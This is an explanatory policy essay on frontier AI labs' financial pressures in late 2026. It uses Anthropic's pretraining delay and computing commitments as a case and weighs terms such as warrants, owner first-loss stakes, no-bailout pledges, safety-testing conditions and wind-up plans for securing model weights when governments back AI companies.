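Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30 that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. Amodei (2026) said in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. No incident prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build more capable ones.

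*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei describing six weeks as very substantial, since leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the pretraining pause postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is low largely because Anthropic's other research continues, so the company can start in January with better methods than it had in November.

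The 14-day wait could matter more. If Anthropic kept to it while AI takes over AI research, the group expects it to postpone full automation of that research by about two weeks, and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, and they leave out the main purpose of the six-week training delay, which is to improve security. If better security stops someone from stealing the next model, the delay was worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive no later than they would have without it.

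Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice.

Google moved much faster in the same months. Artificial Analysis reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) that Gemini 4 Neon, released on November 18, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks. The number of releases is a poor measure of caution, because four modest updates may need less testing than one much more capable model, and a company can test several models at once. But Google's pace is hard to explain if debt is what makes labs hurry, because its advertising business can pay for its data centers, so it needs quick revenue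 from AI less than OpenAI or Anthropic does.

### Computing bills and the need for revenue

The prospectus that Anthropic filed on October 26, before it sold shares to the public, provides the most direct link between a lab's fixed payments and its need to sell. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company had committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud computing, or as much as $750 billion including chip leases. Anthropic owes much of that whether or not anyone uses its models, while many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. It told investors that it must "grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet the commitments.

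This warning connects computing bills to revenue, but not to release dates or testing. Anthropic could also earn more by selling more of its existing models, or by using discounts to persuade customers to sign long contracts, as it has been trying to do. Companies list almost every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of how Anthropic's managers behave. Anthropic announced the training delay about five weeks after filing the prospectus.

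The commitments may also be easier to escape than their total suggests. inter.capital describes a contract under which Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, for a total of up to $45 billion. Either side can leave with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could end the contract for about $3.75 billion.

OpenAI's computing bills are most clearly linked to the timing of its share offering. Sarah Friar, the finance chief, said the company's finances needed to be more stable before it sold shares, especially given its large computing obligations, according to a Reuters report cited in *OpenAI's trillion-dollar question* (Mawson, 2026). Postponing the offering could make OpenAI more dependent on product sales in the meantime, but that is a guess, and Friar's reported remark was not about model releases.

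Lease terms could influence a lab more directly if they required it to launch products by a certain date. The closest example is Google's promise in November to cover Anthropic's rent on three data center buildings in Kentucky. The leases run for 20 years and should bring the developer, TeraWulf, about $19 billion. *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that for the first six years, Google cannot withdraw from a lease as long as its own chips in the building can use at least half of the power reserved for Anthropic's equipment. This condition gives Anthropic a reason to keep using Google's chips, but not to release a model sooner.

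### What six idle weeks would cost

Anthropic spent $9.863 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sacra. Assuming it spent at that rate for a full year, it would spend about $39.5 billion, or $4.6 billion every six weeks. Published figures for the company are hard to reconcile, however. Kahn's figures for computing in the first half of the year add up to $12.1 billion, while Sacra's imply $8.9 billion.

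Anthropic would have wasted the whole $4.6 billion only if it had switched everything off, but it kept serving customers and running smaller experiments. The table shows the cost if different shares of its computing power sat idle. All three shares are assumptions. The last column compares the cost with the $131 billion that Anthropic had on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

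| Share of computing left idle | Cost over six weeks | Share of money on hand |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.5 billion | 0.3% |
| 25% | $1.1 billion | 0.9% |
| 100% | $4.6 billion | 3.5% |

The true share was probably small, because chips meant for pretraining can often do other work. Anthropic had also spent $5 billion on expensive short-term computing in the third quarter, so it may have welcomed some spare capacity.

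A training delay could cost a lab more in lost sales than in idle chips. Anthropic's sales were $16.8 billion in the third quarter, or about $1.3 billion a week. If its next model would raise sales by 20 percent and the delay made the release six weeks late, Anthropic would lose about $1.6 billion of sales, though it would save the cost of serving those customers. If the delay also led customers worth 5 percent of its current sales to switch to a rival for good, it would lose another $3.4 billion every year. The 20 and 5 percent figures are invented, but they show why a lab might worry more about losing business to rivals than about paying rent on idle chips.

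Fixed rent can make it harder for a lab to survive a delay in releasing a model, even though the lab owes the same rent whether or not it delays. At its third-quarter rate of spending, Anthropic could pay for more than three years of computing with its $131 billion and no revenue. A lab with $2 billion and the same bills would run out of money in less than three weeks, so it might release an unfinished model to avoid default. Publicly guaranteeing that lab's rent could help it wait, much as extra cash seems to have made indebted companies' workplaces safer. The same guarantee would make little difference to Anthropic today.

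That could change as the commitments grow. If we also assume that Anthropic's $750 billion would come due evenly over ten years, it would owe $75 billion a year, or about $8.7 billion for six weeks. The same $131 billion would then last less than two years without revenue.

Shareholders could also push a lab to hurry, but Anthropic's did not seem to mind the delay. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the company's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on November 30. Amodei made several other announcements that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay, but they don't seem to have expected it to cost the company much.

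Anthropic's managers can also resist shareholders more easily than most managers can. The company's founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust can choose most of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its legal form requires it to weigh the public benefit of responsible AI development against profit.

Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei was worried about AI but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Delaying the share sale might not have made Anthropic safer, though. The sale brought in new shareholders who want growth, but it also gave the company more cash to sustain itself if it chose to wait.

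### Other reasons to hurry

People inside the labs most readily cite competition as the explanation. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. According to Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to improve AI, and that slowing down would have to involve the whole industry.

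Anthropic then slowed down a little on its own. A lab can evidently wait a few weeks despite competition, though perhaps not a year. Executives also have reasons to emphasize competition, because it makes their haste look unavoidable and supports their case for rules that would bind their rivals too.

Belief in the technology could make labs hurry even without rivals. Amodei started out as a biologist and hopes AI will cure diseases. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Someone who thinks people will die because of each month of delay would want to move fast even without a government guarantee or loan. But the same people slow down when they think a model may be dangerous, so their beliefs better explain why they build AI than when they release it.

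Amodei also argues that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first, and estimates that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. This rivalry makes it very hard to isolate the effect of public support. A government that feared falling behind China might give labs more money and also press them to hurry. The labs with the most support would then release models fastest, even if the money had no effect on how careful they were.

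The labs' behavior in the autumn of 2026 fits competition better than fixed payments as the main cause of haste. Google released four models, while OpenAI canceled one and Anthropic postponed training another. OpenAI and Anthropic had larger bills relative to their income, so they should have moved faster than Google if fixed payments were the main cause. Three companies over a few months are too small a sample to rule fixed payments out, especially as both OpenAI and Anthropic could still raise money easily.

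A lab that rushes to meet fixed payments such as rent is trying to avoid a loss of its own, so its haste is not moral hazard. Finding that heavily indebted labs cut corners would therefore not show that guarantees make labs less careful, and it might even be an argument for guarantees.

### What would show an effect of public backing

The best test would compare a lab before and after it received a guarantee with a similar lab that never got one. Suppose both labs test each new model for 60 days. After the government guarantees the first lab's leases, that lab cuts its testing to 45 days, while the second cuts its testing to 55. Competition or better testing tools might explain the 5-day drop common to both labs, which would leave 10 days as the estimated effect of the guarantee.

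Nobody can yet compare AI labs' caution with and without a public guarantee. When a lab does get one, the government will probably have chosen it for a reason that might also affect its caution, such as its importance to national security or its financial trouble. A surprise decision made for reasons unrelated to the lab's finances or models, like the ending of Germany's bank guarantees after a legal challenge, would show the effect of a guarantee much more clearly.

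Private guarantees are the nearest substitute for government ones, but they are easy to misread. Google agreed to cover Anthropic's Kentucky rent in the same month that Anthropic announced its training delay. The two events are much more likely to be unrelated than to show that the guarantee made Anthropic more cautious. The rent does not start until late 2027, and it averages about $950 million a year, roughly 2.4 percent of Anthropic's computing bill at the third-quarter rate.

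The number of days spent on testing would also be an imperfect measure. AI tools can make tests faster, more capable models may need more tests, and a lab can test for months and then ignore the results. It would help to know how much staff time and computing power each lab spends on safety tests, how often a bad result delays a release, and who can overrule the testers. Outside evaluators working inside a lab could collect this information, and Anthropic has begun working with some.

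There are only a few frontier labs, and each releases a handful of major models a year, so researchers might not be able to distinguish the effect of a guarantee from chance even with good data. In that case, internal records could be more useful than statistics. If an executive proposed in a message to cut a test short because the government would save the company, that would be much stronger evidence of moral hazard than a change in average testing time.

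## Terms that limit risk taking under public support

A government that lends to an AI company or guarantees its debts can set terms that leave owners, managers and lenders with more to lose. Governments have used many such terms when rescuing manufacturers and banks, mainly to limit financial risk taking. Terms meant to make a lab handle dangerous models carefully have almost no track record.

| Term | How it changes incentives | Main target | Record |
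|---|---|---|---|
| Fee based on risk | Owners pay more for a riskier plan | Financial risk | Governments often charge too little |
| First loss on owners | Owners lose money before taxpayers do | Financial risk | Safer banks since 2008, but rescues continued |
| Collateral | Owners lose assets if they default | Financial risk | Works only if the assets keep their value |
| Limits on dividends | Owners cannot withdraw money while taxpayers are at risk | Financial risk | Used at Lockheed and Chrysler; effect unmeasured |
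| Warrants | Taxpayers share the gains from a gamble | Financial risk | Earned money; little sign of less risk taking |
| Power to replace managers | Managers can lose their jobs | Financial risk, possibly caution | Weakened moral hazard at German banks |
| Public shares in a lab | Taxpayers gain when the lab grows | Neither | Untested at a frontier lab |
| Refusing rescues in advance | Owners and lenders expect to bear losses | Financial risk | Hard for governments to keep |
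| Testing and security conditions | A lab loses support if it cuts corners | Caution | Untested |
| Wind-up plan | The state can let a lab fail safely | Both | Mixed at banks, untested at labs |

### The Chrysler guarantee

Chrysler was close to bankruptcy in 1979 when it asked for federal help. The *Chrysler Corporation Loan Guarantee Act of 1979* (1980) authorized guarantees for up to $1.5 billion of new loans, of which the company used $1.2 billion. The guaranteed loans could never exceed the help Chrysler received from others. At least $1.43 billion had to come from lenders, suppliers, state governments, new shareholders and asset sales, and employees had to give up almost $590 million in pay and benefits. Chrysler also had to pledge collateral, and it could not pay dividends while the guarantees lasted.

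Requiring lenders to share the losses in a rescue limits moral hazard, because a bank that expects to lose money still has a reason to check its borrowers. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chrysler Bail-Out Bust* argues that Chrysler had in effect gone bankrupt, since its creditors had to accept sizeable losses.

Chrysler repaid the loans in 1983, seven years before the deadline. That is weak evidence that the terms worked, because trade policy also helped the company. Bickley (2008), in *Chrysler Corporation Loan Guarantee Act of 1979*, notes that Japan began limiting its car exports to the United States in 1981 under American pressure, which let U.S. carmakers charge more. The Treasury lent Chrysler's owner another $4 billion in December 2008, according to the New Bagehot Project's *Resolution and Restructuring*, and the company went bankrupt the next year. The first rescue probably had little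 to do with the second, which came almost three decades and several changes of management later.

### Fees, collateral and control

GAO's *Guidelines For Rescuing Large Failing Firms And Municipalities* (1984) draws lessons from four rescues, including Chrysler's. The head of GAO sat on the board that ran the Chrysler program. The report recommends charging a fee, but not one that covers the government's full risk, because a struggling company needs the cash to recover. This reason for a lower fee is weaker for a healthy utility or hyperscaler, which could afford the full price or do without the guarantee.

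A fee discourages gambling only if it depends on what the company does. In the earlier example of a $100 billion data center project, the guarantor expected to lose $20 billion under the fast plan and nothing under the careful one. If it charged the owners $20 billion for choosing the fast plan, their average gain from that plan would fall from $40 billion to $20 billion, and they would choose the careful plan, which gives them $30 billion. But the guarantor would have to be able to tell the plans apart, which the Energy Department has struggled to do even with nuclear reactors.

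A government can guarantee only part of a loan to give the private lender a reason to study the risk. GAO's *Various Means of Financing a Hypothetical Loan of $1 Billion* (1979) points out that this reduces the government's exposure but raises the interest rate. The higher rate costs the borrower more, but it is also how the market discourages risk taking.

Collateral protects taxpayers only if someone else would buy it. GAO warned that specialized equipment and car parts may be worth very little once a manufacturer closes. AI chips have more potential buyers, but they age quickly. Suppose a company borrows $700 million against $1 billion of chips that lose $200 million of value each year, and repays $100 million a year. After four years it still owes $300 million on chips worth $200 million. Repaying the loan over four years instead of seven would solve this, but it would raise the yearly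 payments to $175 million.

A limit on dividends stops owners from putting money into a project to qualify for a guarantee and then withdrawing it. A fast-growing AI company is unlikely to pay dividends, so the limit would also have to cover share buybacks and payments to related companies.

A government can also demand some control over a company's management. When Congress guaranteed loans to the aircraft maker Lockheed in 1971, it let the board running the program replace Lockheed's managers. The government board overseeing Chrysler's loan guarantees had to review every contract worth $10 million or more. Company officials told GAO that this limit was far too low because Chrysler routinely signed larger contracts. GAO advised government officials to reject plans that were too risky but not to rewrite them, because rewriting them would make the government responsible for the results.

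Of the terms discussed here, the power to dismiss managers has the strongest evidence. Dam and Koetter found that it weakened moral hazard at German banks, while warnings did not. It could also encourage caution if officials could dismiss executives who ignored safety tests. But dismissals might hurt an AI lab more than a bank or a carmaker, because its best researchers could leave with the managers who hired them.

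### Warrants

Chrysler gave the government warrants to buy 14.4 million shares at $13 a share, then bought the warrants back at auction for $311 million, or about $21.60 each.

In 2008 Congress again required warrants, this time from banks that received public capital, so that taxpayers would gain if the banks recovered (Congressional Oversight Panel, 2009). The Treasury invested $204.9 billion in 707 banks through the Capital Purchase Program. Goldman Sachs, which had received $10 billion, paid $1.1 billion to buy back its warrants, while JPMorgan had received $25 billion and its warrants brought in only $950 million (U.S. Treasury, *Warrant Disposition Report*). All the warrants together earned about $8 billion, or 4 percent of the money invested (*The Legacy of TARP's Bank Bailout Known as the Capital Purchase Program*, 2018). By early 2016 the Treasury had received almost $22 billion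 more from the program than it had paid out (GAO, *Troubled Asset Relief Program*, 2016).

Those receipts compensated taxpayers for some of their risk, but they aren't evidence that warrants made banks more careful. Duchin and Sosyura found that banks in the same program made riskier loans after receiving the money. The warrants may have been too small to matter, and a bank that repaid the government could buy them back.

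In theory, warrants can discourage gambling if they take enough of the largest gains. Owners of the $100 billion project would have $30 billion under the careful plan, and an even chance of $80 billion or nothing under the fast plan. If the government took half of their ordinary shares, they would still choose the fast plan, because they would keep an average of $20 billion from it and only $15 billion from the careful one. If the government instead held warrants for half of any value above $30 billion in the owners' stake, the fast plan would leave the owners $55 billion if it succeeded and an average of $27.5 billion, so they would choose the careful plan. The government would then earn nothing from the warrants even though they had worked, so the money warrants raise is a poor measure of how well they work.

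### Making owners pay first

The Energy Department's planned loans for nuclear reactor parts require project owners to commit their own money first. In June 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) offered $17.5 billion for parts that take years to make, enough for ten Westinghouse AP1000 reactors at five sites. Westinghouse and a utility or energy company would jointly own each project, and each owner must commit $500 million before the project can draw federal money.

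If the five projects borrowed equal amounts, each would have $1 billion from its owners and $3.5 billion from the government. If the owners canceled a project after spending their own $1 billion and another $1 billion of the loan, taxpayers would lose money only if the parts sold for less than half of what they cost. At Great Plains, by contrast, the partners supplied only about a fifth of the money spent after their forecasts turned bad.

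The owners' stakes may be smaller than they look. Westinghouse would sell the parts to projects it partly owns, so its profit on the sale could offset some of its $500 million. A utility might recover its share from ratepayers. The most likely buyers of unwanted AP1000 parts are other projects in the same program, which might also be canceling if demand for power had fallen. Even so, these terms are better than letting owners add their money gradually, because a company with doubts about a reactor has to risk its own $500 million at the start.

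After 2008, regulators applied the same principle to banks. They required large banks to fund themselves with more of their owners' money and to issue bonds that regulators can cancel or turn into shares if the bank fails. A bank with $10 of equity and $10 of these bonds for every $100 of assets can lose $20 before depositors or taxpayers lose anything. Regulators also require large banks to plan how they would be closed if they failed.

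The Financial Stability Board, an international body of central banks and regulators, evaluated these reforms in 2021. It found that large banks had become more resilient and measures of moral hazard had improved, but obstacles to closing a large bank safely remained. Interest rates and many other things also changed in those years, so the reforms may not explain all of the improvement.

In March 2023, two rescues showed the limits of the reforms. American regulators protected every deposit at Silicon Valley Bank, although nearly 90 percent were uninsured. The bank's shareholders still lost their investment. Switzerland arranged for UBS to buy Credit Suisse, with public support, instead of carrying out the plan for closing it.

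No similar rule covers neoclouds or AI labs, but a government could write a minimum owners' stake into any guarantee it gave them.

### Public shares in AI labs

OpenAI has reportedly suggested giving the US government a 5 percent stake (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*). The stake would be worth $42.6 billion at the company's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. President Trump said in June that the government might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and called the idea "a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). The government may need an act of Congress to take the shares.

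Public ownership would give taxpayers part of the gains from AI, which is a reasonable aim, but it would do little to limit risk taking. Ordinary shares would reduce private owners' gains by the same proportion whether their plan was careful or reckless.

A government stake in an AI lab would give officials a financial reason to want rapid growth. If a safety rule delayed OpenAI's next model and reduced the company's value by 10 percent, a government with a 5 percent stake would lose about $4.3 billion on paper, and one with a 50 percent stake would lose $42.6 billion. Officials might still put safety first, since governments sometimes regulate state-owned companies strictly, but their conflict of interest would grow with the stake. The government would also lose its investment if the lab failed, so investors might think a rescue more likely.

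Voting rights could instead reduce risk taking. A government with half the votes could order a lab to slow down, though it could also order it to speed up to beat China. A smaller step would be a "golden share", which gives the government a veto without a large financial stake. Washington holds one in U.S. Steel that lets it block factory closures. A golden share with a veto over releasing dangerous models would address risk taking much more directly than a 5 percent stake, but no government has tried one at a frontier lab.

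### Refusing rescues in advance

An implicit guarantee can encourage investors to take risks only if they believe the government might rescue an AI company. The Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) urges Democrats to rule out public money for the industry under any circumstances. *‘Let Them Fail’* (Manríquez, 2026) reports that 13 House Democrats introduced a resolution to that effect in late October.

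The resolution *Expressing the sense of the House of Representatives that Congress must refuse* (Casar, 2026) opposes emergency loans, debt guarantees and public capital for insolvent AI companies and for financial companies that AI losses have pushed toward failure. It calls instead for ordinary bankruptcy, and for executives to give back their gains if they broke the law or took excessive risks.

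The Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* makes the fullest case for this approach, arguing that technology companies can go through bankruptcy more safely than banks. Freezing a large bank's assets would cut off customers from money they need to pay bills, whereas a cloud company can keep its computers running while a court reduces its debts. If a failure threatened the financial system, the government could protect other institutions without saving the AI company.

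The institute bases part of its case on the view that generative AI has little economic value, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's $16.8 billion of sales in a single quarter. The argument for bankruptcy does not depend on that view, because a valuable business can keep operating after its owners lose money.

The main problem with promising no bailout is credibility. Casar's resolution would not be binding even if it passed, as Luckey (2026) notes in *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*, and a later Congress could repeal a binding law. Officials also change their emphasis. David Sacks ruled out a federal bailout in November 2025, but weeks later he wrote of the AI investment boom: "A reversal would risk recession. We can’t afford to go backwards." The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* argues that the government has already begun a bailout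 through tax credits, direct investment and other support. Most of this support does not cover losses, so calling it a bailout is a stretch, but it gives investors some reason to doubt such a promise.

A government's promise not to rescue AI companies is more believable when keeping it would cost less. Suppose letting a group of these companies fail would cost the country $100 billion, while rescuing them would cost $40 billion. Investors will expect a rescue whatever Congress has said. If better preparation reduced the cost of failure to $30 billion, the government would have no reason to step in. In *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts* (Hendrix, 2026), the policy researcher Asad Ramzanali says lawmakers should prepare for a crash now instead of improvising during one. Limiting how much insurers and other lenders can lose on AI would probably do more to convince investors than repeating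 the promise.

Even a credible refusal to bail out labs might not make them careful with dangerous models. A well-funded lab would have more reason to avoid financial trouble, but a lab close to bankruptcy would have little to lose by releasing an untested model that might save it.

### Conditions on testing and security

A government could require a lab to test its models and protect their weights in return for support. Public loans have carried nonfinancial conditions before, as when Chrysler had to produce an energy-saving plan that satisfied its federal board. Safety conditions would be a poor fit for the 2026 energy loans, because those loans go to utilities that have no say in how a lab trains its models. Such conditions would make more sense in a guarantee of a lab's own lease or debt.

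A promise to spend 60 days testing each model would be easy to check, but a lab could keep it without testing carefully. A better condition might let outside testers examine the model, inspect the lab's security and report what they found. The lab could also promise not to release a model that failed agreed tests.

The penalty is harder to design. If the government demanded immediate repayment, it could bankrupt the lab and lose its own money, so the lab might not believe the threat. A small penalty could be too weak. For example, raising the fee on a $10 billion loan by one percentage point would cost the lab $100 million a year, compared with the $1.6 billion in sales lost to a six-week delay in the earlier example. Withholding the next part of a loan would be a stronger threat, but only while the lab still needed the money.

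The loan could also let a lab postpone payments while it fixes a model that failed a safety test. This would relieve the kind of financial pressure that seems to have made some workplaces more dangerous. Interest would still build up, so a lab short of cash would have less reason to invent a safety problem.

### Winding up a failed lab

Bankruptcy at an AI lab could leave its model weights less secure. Security staff might leave if their pay were in doubt, just as creditors were looking for assets to sell. The weights could be among the most valuable of those assets, and a court trying to repay creditors would have reason to favor the highest bidder. The government can block some foreign buyers on national security grounds, but it cannot undo a theft, and stolen weights are easy to copy.

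A lab's wind-up plan would specify who controls the model weights, who may buy them and when the lab must delete them. It would also need a cash reserve that creditors could not claim. If guarding the weights and keeping essential services running cost $50 million a month, a six-month reserve would be $300 million. Similarly, American nuclear plant owners already have to set aside money to dismantle their reactors. Lenders might charge a lab more if the plan limited what they could sell, but keeping a dangerous model secure is worth the extra cost.

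Experience with banks suggests that officials may abandon such a plan in a crisis, so regulators would need to rehearse it while the lab was healthy. A workable plan would also make a refusal to rescue the lab more believable. Without one, a government might rescue the lab to keep its models from being stolen, even if it cared nothing for the shareholders.
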